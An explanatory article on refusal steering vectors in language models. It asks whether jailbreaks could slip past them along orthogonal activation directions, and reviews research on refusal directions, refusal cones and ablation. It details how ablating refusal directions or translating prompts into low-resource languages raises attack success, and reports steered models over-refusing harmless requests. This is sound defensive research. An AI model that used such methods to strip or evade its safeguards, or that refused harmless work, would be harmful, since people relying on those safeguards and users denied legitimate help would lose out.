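# Whether new jailbreaks can bypass a refusal steering vector through directions orthogonal to it

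## What is a refusal steering vector, and what does "orthogonal to it" mean?

A refusal steering vector is a list of numbers that a developer adds to a language model's internal state while the model runs, so that the model declines harmful requests. This is a form of activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by editing its internal state, without retraining it or rewriting its instructions. The developer computes the vector once from example prompts and does not change it afterwards. An attacker might therefore look for an input that changes the internal state in a direction the vector does not affect, and get the harmful answer anyway.

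### Refusal and jailbreaks

Developers train chat models to answer most requests and refuse some, usually because the request is harmful. Researchers call it over-refusal when a model refuses a harmless request. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

Known jailbreaks still work on many systems. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) compares systems' responses to harmful prompts with and without published attack techniques, across eleven hazard categories, and reports that the attacks often substantially weaken safeguards that hold up against the plain prompts. Results vary a lot by developer. In the tests behind *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which automatically combined more than 60 common jailbreaks, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were vulnerable to numerous "universal"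 jailbreaks (ones that work across many requests). Both projects started from known techniques and tested whole products, so their results are weak evidence of how a steering vector would fare against a new attack.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds one vector per token, called the token's activation. In many models with seven or eight billion parameters, this vector has 4,096 entries.

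Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the computation as a sum. A token's vector starts out as its embedding, a learned list of numbers for that token. Each layer then adds a contribution from attention, which brings in information from that token and the ones before it, and another from a small network called an MLP, which processes each position separately:

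$$\tilde{h}^{(l)} = h^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}, \qquad h^{(l+1)} = \tilde{h}^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{h}^{(l)})$$

The running sum is called the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds to it, and after the last layer the model turns it into probabilities for the next token. Because layers add to the sum rather than overwrite it, a vector added at a middle layer stays there for later layers to read unless one of them cancels it. Adding a vector at a single layer can therefore change the whole answer.

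Steering also relies on the hypothesis that models represent many concepts as directions in activation space, so that an activation further along a direction represents more of that concept. This hypothesis comes from mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as studying a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

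### How a developer finds the vector

The usual recipe is the difference in means. Run the model on a set of harmful prompts and average the activations, do the same for harmless prompts, and subtract:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h(t)$$

Dividing $r$ by its own length gives $\hat{r}$, a vector of length 1 that records only the direction.

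The formula does not specify where in the model to measure. Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute a separate $r$ for every layer and every token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. They then tested the candidates on a further 32 prompts of each kind and kept the one that best caused refusal when added, prevented refusal when removed, and otherwise changed the model's behaviour little. "The" refusal direction is therefore the best-scoring of many candidates, which is relevant to whether there are others.

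Papers also differ in which activations they contrast. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen et al., 2025) defines the vector as the average activation on prompts the model refused minus the average on prompts it complied with. *PatchBench* (2026), a study of the side effects of such interventions, pairs each harmless prompt with a refusing ending and with a complying one, and takes the main axis along which the activations differ. Because the prompt is the same in both cases, that axis should mostly reflect refusal itself, whereas a harmful-minus-harmless average could also capture other differences between harmful and harmless prompts. These methods may therefore yield different vectors.

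### Adding the direction and erasing it

Any activation splits into a part along $\hat{r}$ and a remainder:

$$h = (\hat{r}^{\top}h)\,\hat{r} + h_{\perp}$$

Here $\hat{r}^{\top}h$ is a single number, the component of $h$ along $\hat{r}$, computed by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The rest of the activation is $h_{\perp}$.

A defender adds the direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha\hat{r}$$

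The number $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. Steering raises the component along $\hat{r}$ by $\alpha$, whatever it was before, and leaves $h_{\perp}$ unchanged. (Sheng and colleagues write $h + \lambda r$, where $r$ is not normalized, which is equivalent with $\alpha = \lambda\lVert r\rVert$.)

Steering strength has a practical limit, so a defender cannot counter every new attack by increasing it. The vector is added to every prompt, including harmless ones, and Sheng and colleagues consider plain steering of this kind infeasible for real deployment because it causes over-refusal. *PatchBench* found the same trade-off. It used a validation set to choose a steering strength that would maximize refusal of harmful prompts while limiting the damage to response quality, but performance on harmless prompts still dropped noticeably.

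The other basic operation, directional ablation, erases the direction:

$$h' = h - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}h$$

Ablation sets the component along $\hat{r}$ to zero and again leaves $h_{\perp}$ unchanged. Arditi and colleagues applied it at every layer and token position, so the model could not represent the direction anywhere in its residual stream, and it refused far fewer harmful requests. Ablation doesn't help a defender, but researchers use it to test whether a direction matters for refusal, and people who have a copy of a model's weights can use it as an attack.

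Both operations need access to the model's internals, so *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) classes steering and ablation attacks as white-box methods, which require the attacker to see and change what happens inside the model. A jailbreak prompt needs no such access. *SoK* (2026), a systematic study of jailbreak robustness, describes a black-box attacker as one who can only send inputs and read outputs, but who may revise the prompt after each refusal and practise on a different model. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and gradients and can use them to optimise a prompt.

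The defence is only worth discussing if the defender controls the running model, because anyone who can edit its activations can subtract the steering vector. The relevant attacker can only send the model text, but may have first studied a public copy of the weights.

### Orthogonality and cosine similarity

Two vectors are orthogonal when they are at right angles, which means that multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives zero. Cosine similarity is that sum divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. It ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (orthogonal) to -1 (opposite directions).

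Two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Let $\hat{r} = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ be the refusal direction and $d = (0.8,\ -0.6)$ another direction of length 1. Their product is $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$, so they are orthogonal. Take an activation $h = (2,\ 1)$ and change it in various ways:

| What happens to the activation | Result | Component along $\hat{r}$ | Cosine similarity with $\hat{r}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
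| Nothing | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.89 |
| Steering with a dose of 3 | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 | 0.98 |
| Directional ablation | (0.8, -0.6) | 0 | 0 |
| Shift of 5 along $d$ | (6, -2) | 2 | 0.32 |
| Shift of 5 along $d$, then steering with a dose of 3 | (7.8, 0.4) | 5 | 0.64 |

The shift along $d$ is the kind of change an orthogonal jailbreak would make. It leaves the component along $\hat{r}$ at 2, and the steering vector still raises that component to 5. But the steering vector doesn't undo the shift, so the next layer receives all of it.

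In the last column, the shift along $d$ cut the cosine similarity from 0.89 to 0.32 by making the rest of the vector longer, without reducing the component along $\hat{r}$. So if a jailbreak lowers the cosine similarity between an activation and the refusal direction, it may have suppressed the refusal component or left it unchanged.

### Almost every direction is nearly orthogonal

In two dimensions, only one line is orthogonal to $\hat{r}$, but in 4,096 dimensions the orthogonal directions fill a 4,095-dimensional space, and most other directions are nearly orthogonal to $\hat{r}$.

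The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) contains a short argument for this. Pick a direction at random, as a vector of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, and choose the coordinate axes so that $\hat{r}$ is the first axis. The cosine similarity between the two is then just the random vector's first coordinate, $x_1$. The squares of all $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square must average $1/d$. The average of $x_1$ itself is zero by symmetry. Its standard deviation is therefore

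$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{4096}} = \frac{1}{64} \approx 0.016$$

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a paper on search systems, calculates the same baseline for vectors with 768 entries. The cosine similarity between random pairs has a standard deviation of about 0.036, and more than 99.7% of pairs fall within three standard deviations of zero. In 4,096 dimensions, three standard deviations is about 0.047, so nearly all random directions lie within three degrees of a right angle to the steering vector.

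It is therefore unsurprising when a change in a model's activations is nearly orthogonal to the refusal direction. Even if the change has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with $\hat{r}$, about 13 standard deviations above what chance would give, only 4% of its squared length lies along $\hat{r}$. This chance baseline is rough because it assumes that directions are spread evenly over the whole space, and a trained model's activations may not be. A direction matters if moving along it changes what the model does. A typical random direction has no particular connection with refusal, so an attacker would gain nothing from pushing activations along it.

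### Three separate questions

Discussions of orthogonal jailbreaks tend to conflate three questions: whether the model contains other directions that control refusal, whether prompts can move activations along them, and whether a defence built on one vector then fails.

Researchers can test whether other refusal directions exist without writing any jailbreaks. They choose a direction orthogonal to $\hat{r}$, add it to the model's activations or ablate it, and check whether refusal changes. Orthogonal directions can still affect each other, because later layers can mix directions that were separate at an earlier layer. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that intervening on either of two orthogonal refusal directions changed how strongly the other appeared in the model's activations.

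Prompts may not be able to produce the same activations as direct editing, because text gives much coarser control. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under realistic assumptions, a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt produces. In the paper's tests on a version of Llama-3-8B with extra training against internal perturbations, a simple text-only attack succeeded on none of 572 harmful prompts, while steering the model away from refusal succeeded on 91%. For the ordinary Llama-3-8B, the figures were 93% and 99%. Finding a direction that works in the laboratory therefore doesn't prove that a user could exploit it with a prompt.

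The theorem covers only exact matches, and Mishra and colleagues leave approximate ones to future work. Prompts are countable and activation space is continuous, so no prompt can exactly reach nearly every point in that space, and even a tiny random nudge would produce an "unreachable" state. A jailbreak only has to move the activation far enough for the model to answer, which doesn't require reproducing a steered state. In an experiment on a model with one billion parameters, Mishra and colleagues also found that longer jailbreak prompts succeeded more often while the activations moved further from the steered ones. They take this to mean that the prompts work by a different mechanism, and they may be right. The steered activations had the refusal direction subtracted, so a prompt that only weakened the refusal component would have moved the activations closer to them. The growing distance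 therefore points to changes in other directions. But the overall distance can't show whether the refusal component also fell, because a large enough shift in other directions would hide the fall.

Even if prompts can move activations along a second refusal direction, the defence may still hold. If the two-dimensional model above refused whenever the component along $\hat{r}$ exceeded 4, the steered activation in the table's last row would produce a refusal despite the large shift along $d$. The shift helps the attacker only if later layers respond to it strongly enough to outweigh the dose. A defence can also fail without any orthogonal movement. For example, a prompt that pushes the component along $\hat{r}$ from 2 to -2 leaves it at 1 after a dose of 3, well below the threshold. A successful attack on a steered model is therefore not by itself evidence of an orthogonal bypass. To show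 one, an experimenter has to measure how far the activation moved along $\hat{r}$ and in other directions, then check which movement made the model answer.

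## How good is the evidence that refusal depends on a single direction?

There is strong evidence that one direction can switch refusal on and off for plain harmful requests in open-weight chat models. The evidence that no other direction can do so is much weaker, and a defender who relies on one fixed vector needs both claims to be true.

### The original experiments

The single-direction claim comes from Arditi and colleagues, who studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. In Llama-3 8B, they searched 160 candidates for the best vector, one for each of five token positions at each of 32 layers.

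To compare candidates quickly, they measured the log-odds that the first token of an answer would be one of the few tokens with which the model tends to open its refusals. A positive value means the model is more likely than not to start refusing. They considered only candidates that made the average log-odds positive when added on harmless prompts, and chose the one whose ablation lowered the log-odds most on harmful prompts. They also excluded the last 20% of the layers, because a direction from there might only block particular opening words.

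For the main tests, they ablated the winning direction while the model answered 100 new harmful requests, and added it at a single layer while the model answered 100 harmless ones. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and few of the harmless ones. Ablation sharply reduced refusal of the harmful requests. In Llama-3 8B, the refusal rate fell from 95% to 1%, and the share of answers that a safety classifier rated safe fell from 97% to 15%. The 15% is higher than the 1% because an answer can avoid every standard refusal phrase and still be harmless, for example by correcting a false premise. Adding the direction increased refusal of the harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

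Two checks make it unlikely that ablation produced these results by damaging the models. Llama-3 8B scored 65.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, before ablation and 65.0% after. Most other capability scores across the 13 models also barely changed, although all 13 did worse on a test of truthfulness. The ablated Llama-3 8B could also still repeat a standard refusal sentence when asked, so ablation hadn't just blocked the words.

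Adding the direction worked better in some models than in others. After addition, the average log-odds of a refusal opening on the validation prompts correspond to odds of more than 900 to 1 for Gemma 7B, but only about 1.1 to 1 for Llama-3 70B. The selection test added each vector at its original length, so a longer vector might have closed the gap. Arditi and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to larger or proprietary models.

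### Llama-2 and its system prompt

One result in the same paper fits the single-direction account less well. Arditi and colleagues made the ablation permanent by editing the weights, which is mathematically equivalent to removing the direction while the model runs. They tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard set for comparing jailbreaks, with and without each model's default system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent.

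| Model with the direction removed | Default system prompt | No system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0 | 79.2 |

Llama-2's default system prompt includes explicit safety rules, while Qwen's only describes a helpful assistant. This wording can't explain the whole difference in attack success. When Arditi and colleagues gave the Llama-2 prompt to the edited Qwen models, attack success was still 75.5% for the 7B model and 78.0% for the 14B model. Across 12 different system prompts, attack success averaged 30.0% for the edited Llama-2 7B (standard deviation 23.3 points) and 76.7% for the edited Qwen 7B (5.9 points). Arditi and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 may respond more strongly to system-level instructions.

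If so, Llama-2 can withhold harmful answers without the ablated direction. It might use a second refusal direction, or a slightly different version of the first. The chat templates used to extract the direction contained no system prompt, and the best vector with a system prompt could be different. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. HarmBench also counts harmful outputs rather than refusals, so some of the failed attacks may have produced vague answers instead of refusals.

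### Necessary and sufficient, but not unique

Arditi and colleagues conclude that removing the direction stops refusal and that adding it causes refusal. Even if both claims hold for every test prompt, a different direction could matter just as much for refusal.

Suppose a model refuses only when its activation has a component above 3 along both $\hat{r}$ and an orthogonal direction $d$. Suppose also that ordinary prompts, harmful or not, all have a component of 5 along $d$, perhaps because $d$ represents the text being a request addressed to the assistant.

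| Prompt and intervention | Along $\hat{r}$ | Along $d$ | Does the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, unchanged | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Harmful, $\hat{r}$ ablated | 0 | 5 | No |
| Harmless, unchanged | 0 | 5 | No |
| Harmless, $\hat{r}$ added with a dose of 5 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Harmful, $d$ ablated | 5 | 0 | No |

Ablating $d$ also stops refusal, and adding more of $\hat{r}$ would not bring it back. An experimenter who saw only the first four rows, which reproduce the published pattern, would miss this and call $\hat{r}$ necessary and sufficient. The usual method for finding refusal directions, taking a difference in means, would also miss $d$. The average harmful activation is (5, 5) and the average harmless one is (0, 5), so their difference is (5, 0), which has no component along $d$. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of prompts have in common, even if refusal depends on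 it.

Ablation is better at ruling out backup directions. If a second direction could trigger refusal by itself on these prompts, the model would have kept refusing after $\hat{r}$ was removed. Llama-3 8B almost never did, so it probably had no working backup on those 100 requests, whereas Llama-2 with its system prompt may have had one. A backup would help the defender, but a prerequisite like $d$ would hurt, because an attacker could remove it while the steering vector is still in place. The ablation experiment can't detect such a prerequisite.

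The addition experiment doesn't settle this either, because it used ordinary harmless instructions. It shows that adding $\hat{r}$ is sufficient to cause refusal when the rest of the activation looks normal, but a jailbreak may make the rest look quite abnormal.

There is some evidence that refusal requires more than a large component along $\hat{r}$. Arditi and colleagues took the direction from four chat models and looked for it in the corresponding base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse. Harmful prompts also produced activations with high cosine similarity to the direction in the base models, yet base models don't refuse. Later training must have added something, which could be a second direction like $d$ or a change in how later layers respond to $\hat{r}$. Arditi and colleagues leave open what the direction means, and say that it could represent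 harm or danger.

The selection procedure also favours a single-direction answer. It scores vectors one at a time and keeps the best, so the result would leave out a second vector that pointed elsewhere and worked nearly as well. It doesn't test whether two weaker directions together control refusal better than one strong one. The final tests used new prompts, so this selection doesn't make the result a statistical fluke, but it does limit the conclusion. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how to extract the direction.

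### Transfer across languages

If the refusal direction only captured features of English wording, ablating it should not increase compliance with harmful prompts in other languages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by translating 572 harmful test prompts into 13 other languages and ablating the direction derived from English prompts in models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama-3 and Gemma-2 families. Compliance rose substantially in every model and language.

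Ablating a direction extracted from German, Chinese or Thai prompts also brought compliance close to 90% or higher in all the languages where the model normally refuses, in each of the three models used for this test (Gemma-2 9B, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B). Adding a direction from English, German or Thai reduced compliance to near zero in most languages. The directions from different languages were roughly parallel.

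Yoruba was the exception. The same three models complied with 57% to 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba before any intervention, and adding the English refusal direction to Gemma-2 9B reduced compliance only from 58% to 28%.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B with three more languages that have little training data. The unmodified model complied with 5% of harmful prompts in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Ablating the English direction raised compliance to at least 97% in all four languages. The table shows the compliance rates for the other directions.

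| Direction ablated | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 25 | 88 | 92 |
| English | 100 | 100 | 98 | 99 |
| Belarusian | 93 | 96 | 90 | 97 |
| Bashkir | 6 | 44 | 72 | 85 |
| Tajik | 33 | 72 | 89 | 92 |

Ivanova concludes that directions from languages where the model rarely refuses are too weak or noisy to control refusal reliably in any language. This fits the Bashkir results fairly well but understates the effect of the Tajik direction, since ablating it raised compliance from 5% to 33% in English and from 25% to 72% in Belarusian. The Tajik direction was nearly orthogonal to the English one at the layer where Ivanova extracted the English direction, so this could be weak evidence of a second direction that affects refusal. However, she used one model and machine translations, and the Tajik refusal signal aligned better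 with the English one at earlier layers, so the two may not be separate.

Adding the English refusal direction gave the more worrying result for a steering defence. It reduced compliance with harmful prompts from 25% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. In Bashkir and Tajik, the model still answered many harmful prompts that were unlike those used to build the vector.

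*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) offers an explanation of translation jailbreaks that doesn't require a second direction. The study tested Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya-Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, in 18 languages. In Llama-3.1 8B, the average attack success rate of plain translation rose from about 8% in the best-resourced languages to over 70% in the less-resourced ones. A simple classifier could still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones using the model's activations, except in the lowest-resourced languages. The researchers infer that the activations often encode the harm, but that their component along the refusal direction is too small to trigger refusal.

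If that were the whole explanation, a large enough dose of the refusal direction should restore refusal. The partial effect in Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik could mean that the dose was too small, or that refusal in those languages also depends on something the vector doesn't supply. Testing a range of doses would help distinguish these explanations. If compliance levelled off well above zero as the dose increased, the second would become much more plausible.

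The transfer results show that the direction doesn't depend on English wording, at least in languages where the model has learned to refuse. They are much weaker evidence that it is the only direction refusal depends on, because the prompts were translations of the same requests and both studies used the same kind of search for one best vector.

### How many dimensions does steering need?

A different team (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) compared single directions with sets of several in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. They call a behaviour "$t$-dimensionally steerable" if control improves as the number of directions grows to $t$ and then levels off. Control requires that adding the directions causes the behaviour, ablating them stops it, and the answers stay coherent.

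They derived directions from 200 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, then tested sets of one, two, three and five directions on Qwen2.5 3B and Llama-3.1 8B. One direction was enough for refusal of harmful requests, and adding more brought little or no improvement. Ablating one direction stopped refusal even when the prompt included an instruction to decline harmful requests. The Llama-2 result may therefore be peculiar to that family or its system prompt.

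This supports the claim that one direction is enough better than the original experiments did, because larger sets of directions were also tested and did no better. But refusal can be "one-dimensionally steerable" even if more than one direction works. If ablating the first direction stops nearly all refusals, ablating a second as well can't improve the score much, even if ablating the second alone would have worked just as well.

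Wang, Miehling and colleagues found several directions that worked about equally well. They extracted them with three methods: K-means, which with a single cluster gives the average difference; singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the main axis of the raw differences; and principal component analysis (PCA), which subtracts the average difference and then finds the main axis of what remains. All three gave effective directions in Qwen2.5 3B, but only K-means and SVD did in Llama-3.1 8B. The agreement between K-means and SVD isn't very surprising, because the main SVD axis points almost the same way as the average difference when that average is large compared with the variation around it. The PCA result in Qwen2.5 3B is stronger evidence of a different direction because PCA removes the average difference, although its main axis may still partly overlap with the average difference.

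The one-dimensional result also applies only to refusal triggered by harmful content. When the models were instructed to refuse every request, ablating the directions from the harmful-prompt experiment did little to stop them. Ablating five directions extracted specifically from general refusals was not enough either. It had little effect in Llama-3.1 8B and made Qwen2.5 3B's answers much less coherent. Both models can therefore refuse by some means that the safety direction doesn't control.

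Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, report a similar split. They computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including safety refusals and refusals of requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Ablating the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% for several other kinds. But adding any of the 11 directions increased refusals in much the same way. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) likewise found that directions for "I don't know" refusals and for safety refusals both generally made models refuse more, though the size of the effect varied widely between model families.

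More than one direction can therefore cause refusal. This doesn't prove that the model has 11 separate mechanisms, because most of the directions that Joad and colleagues compared in Gemma-2 9B had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another. At a similarity of 0.5, steering by 10 along one direction also adds 5 along the other, and that shared part could be causing the refusal. Tests of orthogonal directions avoid this overlap.

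## Do models contain other directions that control refusal?

Yes, other directions control refusal, at least in the small open models that researchers have examined most closely. Ablating any of several directions can stop a model from refusing, and some of these ablations leave the difference in means almost unchanged. Most of these directions are weaker than the difference in means, and researchers found nearly all of them by editing activations directly.

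### Two requirements for a refusal direction

The most detailed evidence comes from *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues studied seven chat models from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They require a refusal direction to have two properties:

- Monotonic scaling: adding more of the direction makes the model more likely to refuse, and subtracting more makes it less likely.
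- Surgical ablation: ablating the direction makes the model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse, without changing how it answers harmless ones.

Arditi and colleagues applied similar tests, but only to candidate directions they had already computed as differences in means. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for the properties directly. They started with a random vector and improved it by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes in whatever way most improves the result. Such a search could in principle find a direction that harmful and harmless prompts share, which a difference in means would cancel out.

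On JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, ablating the direction from this search gave an attack success rate of roughly 53% to 80%, depending on the model. Ablating the difference in means gave almost the same range. But ablating the new direction lowered scores on a test of truthfulness by about 40% less on average than ablating the difference in means. In Gemma 2 2B, adding the new direction also gave an equal or better trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones at every strength tested.

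The difference in means is therefore not the only vector that works, or even the best one. But this comparison can't show that the two vectors represent different things, because the basic search could have found a slightly improved version of the difference in means.

The comparison explains why earlier work might have found only one good candidate. Wollschläger and colleagues applied Arditi and colleagues' selection test to the differences in means from every layer and token position in Qwen2.5 7B, and only one passed.

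### Refusal cones

To find several directions at once, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for sets of orthogonal vectors of length 1, $b_1, \dots, b_N$, that control refusal both individually and in combination. The combinations form a refusal cone:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

The weights $\lambda_i$ can't be negative because subtracting a refusal direction makes refusal less likely. A three-dimensional cone is shaped like the corner of a room. The three edges that meet in the corner are $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$, and every arrow from the corner into the room should be a refusal direction.

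Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. They checked each cone by drawing 256 random directions from it, ablating each one separately and measuring the attack success rate. As the number of dimensions grew, the success rate for the worst directions fell sharply, and it fell faster in the smaller Qwen2.5 models than in the larger ones. They suggest that larger models have more room for distinct refusal directions, since an activation has 5,120 entries in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model.

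In Gemma 2 2B, the cone of directions that control refusal seems to have at most four dimensions. When Wollschläger and colleagues tried several directions from a cone on each prompt and counted the best result, attack success rose with the size of the cone up to four dimensions and then levelled off. At five dimensions, the weakest directions also became markedly worse. The researchers think the model probably doesn't support a larger cone, but their search could also have missed a fifth vector.

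Different directions in the four-dimensional cone also worked on somewhat different prompts. With few attempts per prompt, varying the direction succeeded more often than sampling repeatedly with one direction. With more attempts, the randomness of sampling mattered more than the choice of direction.

Causing refusal was easier than preventing it. In the Qwen2.5 models, most directions still caused refusal when added, even in high-dimensional cones where ablating some of them no longer prevented it. A defender may therefore have many usable steering vectors. An attacker can use only directions whose removal or reversal prevents refusal, and there seem to be fewer of these.

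### Could a single direction produce a cone?

A refusal cone sounds like proof that refusal has several mechanisms, but a model with just one refusal direction can have a cone too. Suppose a model refuses whenever the component along $\hat{r}$ exceeds 3, and nothing else matters. Let $d$ be an irrelevant direction orthogonal to $\hat{r}$, and define

$$b_1 = \frac{\hat{r} + d}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b_2 = \frac{\hat{r} - d}{\sqrt{2}}$$

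These two vectors are orthogonal to each other, but each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with $\hat{r}$, so adding either one raises the component along $\hat{r}$. If a harmful prompt has a component of 5 along $\hat{r}$ and 0 along $d$, ablating either vector leaves 2.5 along $\hat{r}$, so the model answers. Every direction between them works at least as well. An experimenter would find a two-dimensional refusal cone even though the model has only one refusal direction.

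In general, $N$ orthogonal vectors can each have a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{N}$ with $\hat{r}$, which is 0.5 for four vectors and 0.45 for five. The directions in the middle of the cone are closest to $\hat{r}$, and those at the edges are furthest from it. As the cone gains dimensions, its edges become less similar to $\hat{r}$, so they should work less well while the middle stays effective. This resembles the measured results, and Wollschläger and colleagues note that the edges tend to degrade first.

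Ablating a direction that has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with $\hat{r}$ removes only 20% of the component along $\hat{r}$, which would rarely be enough to stop refusal. So a single direction would be a poor explanation if all five edges of a cone worked well, but it is still plausible when some edges are weak, as in many of the larger cones.

The cone results don't show whether an attacker can avoid a steering vector, because the cone's edges are orthogonal to one another but each may overlap with the steering vector. A better test uses a direction orthogonal to the steering vector itself.

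### Orthogonal directions can affect each other

Wollschläger and colleagues tested this by repeating their search and requiring the result to be orthogonal to the difference in means. They found such a direction, but it wasn't independent of the difference in means.

If $u$ and $v$ are orthogonal, ablating $v$ does not immediately change the component along $u$, but it can change how much later layers add along $u$. Suppose a later layer adds 0.8 times the component along $v$ to the component along $u$. A prompt with a component of 5 along $v$ would then gain 4 along $u$. If an experimenter ablates $v$ before that layer, the prompt gains nothing along $u$.

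Wollschläger and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each direction and the activations of 128 harmful prompts at every layer. Ablating the orthogonal direction reduced the activations' similarity to the difference in means in later layers, and ablating the difference in means reduced their similarity to the orthogonal direction. Results were similar on two other models.

An attack that exploits this interaction doesn't necessarily bypass a steering vector. Removing an orthogonal direction early in the model may prevent refusal only because later layers then produce less of the refusal direction. In that case, a steering vector added at one of those later layers could add it back, and an attacker would need a direction that affects refusal in some other way.

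### Representational independence

To look for such directions, Wollschläger and colleagues use a stricter criterion. Two directions $u$ and $v$ are representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the other equally present at every layer, as measured by cosine similarity:

$$\cos\big(h^{(l)}, u\big) = \cos\big(h^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(v)}, u\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos\big(h^{(l)}, v\big) = \cos\big(h^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(u)}, v\big)$$

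Here $h^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(v)}$ is the activation at layer $l$ after ablating $v$ throughout the model. Two overlapping directions would normally fail this test, because ablating one would also remove the part they share.

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for a refusal direction that was representationally independent of the difference in means, then for another that was independent of both, and so on. They found several, each with a much higher attack success rate than a random direction, though later ones tended to be weaker than earlier ones. They suggest that each new condition makes the search harder, or that a model has only a few such directions.

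Even the first independent direction was much weaker than the difference in means. Ablating this direction succeeded about 36% of the time in the model that the researchers used for a follow-up test. In that test, they also showed that prompts can weaken the direction.

In Gemma 2 2B, attack success rose with each additional independent direction the researchers ablated. With four or more, it exceeded the rate from ablating the difference in means, although further gains were small. Ablating differences in means from several layers gave no such improvement. This suggests that the independent directions affect different parts of refusal, while the differences in means are versions of the same signal.

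These results are the best evidence so far that refusal requires more than the difference-in-means direction. After the researchers ablated an independent direction, the activations aligned with the difference in means about as well as before, but the model answered some harmful requests that it would normally refuse.

A strong enough steering vector might restore refusal, but the experiment didn't test one.

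The directions also may not be fully independent. The search penalizes violations of the criterion but doesn't rule them out. It applies the penalty only to the first 90% of the layers, so a direction it finds could still influence the difference in means in the last few. The results also varied a lot between runs, so the researchers trained five candidates for each direction and kept the best. Another team repeating the search might get different vectors.

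The number of independent directions could be higher or lower than these searches suggest. Wollschläger and colleagues trained all their directions on the same target answers, which they produced by ablating or adding the difference in means. They acknowledge that this may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms, and that they can't rule out other regions of activation space that control refusal. Their largest model has 14 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger models behind most commercial products.

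### Estimates for newer models

*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) looks for multiple refusal directions in Qwen3 models, which can reason at length before they answer. Winninger trains a classifier to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones from the model's activations, then finds the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest. The method takes seconds on a laptop, compared with hours for the refusal-cone search.

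He removed one, three or five of these directions from each model and tested it on harmful requests without any jailbreak. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, including those for removing a single difference-in-means direction for comparison.

| Model | Unmodified | Difference in means | One direction | Three directions | Five directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 65 | 77 | 75 | 96 |
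| Qwen3 1.7B | 20 | 80 | 73 | 72 | 94 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2 | 51 | 52 | 83 | 92 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 7 | 20 | 62 | 73 |
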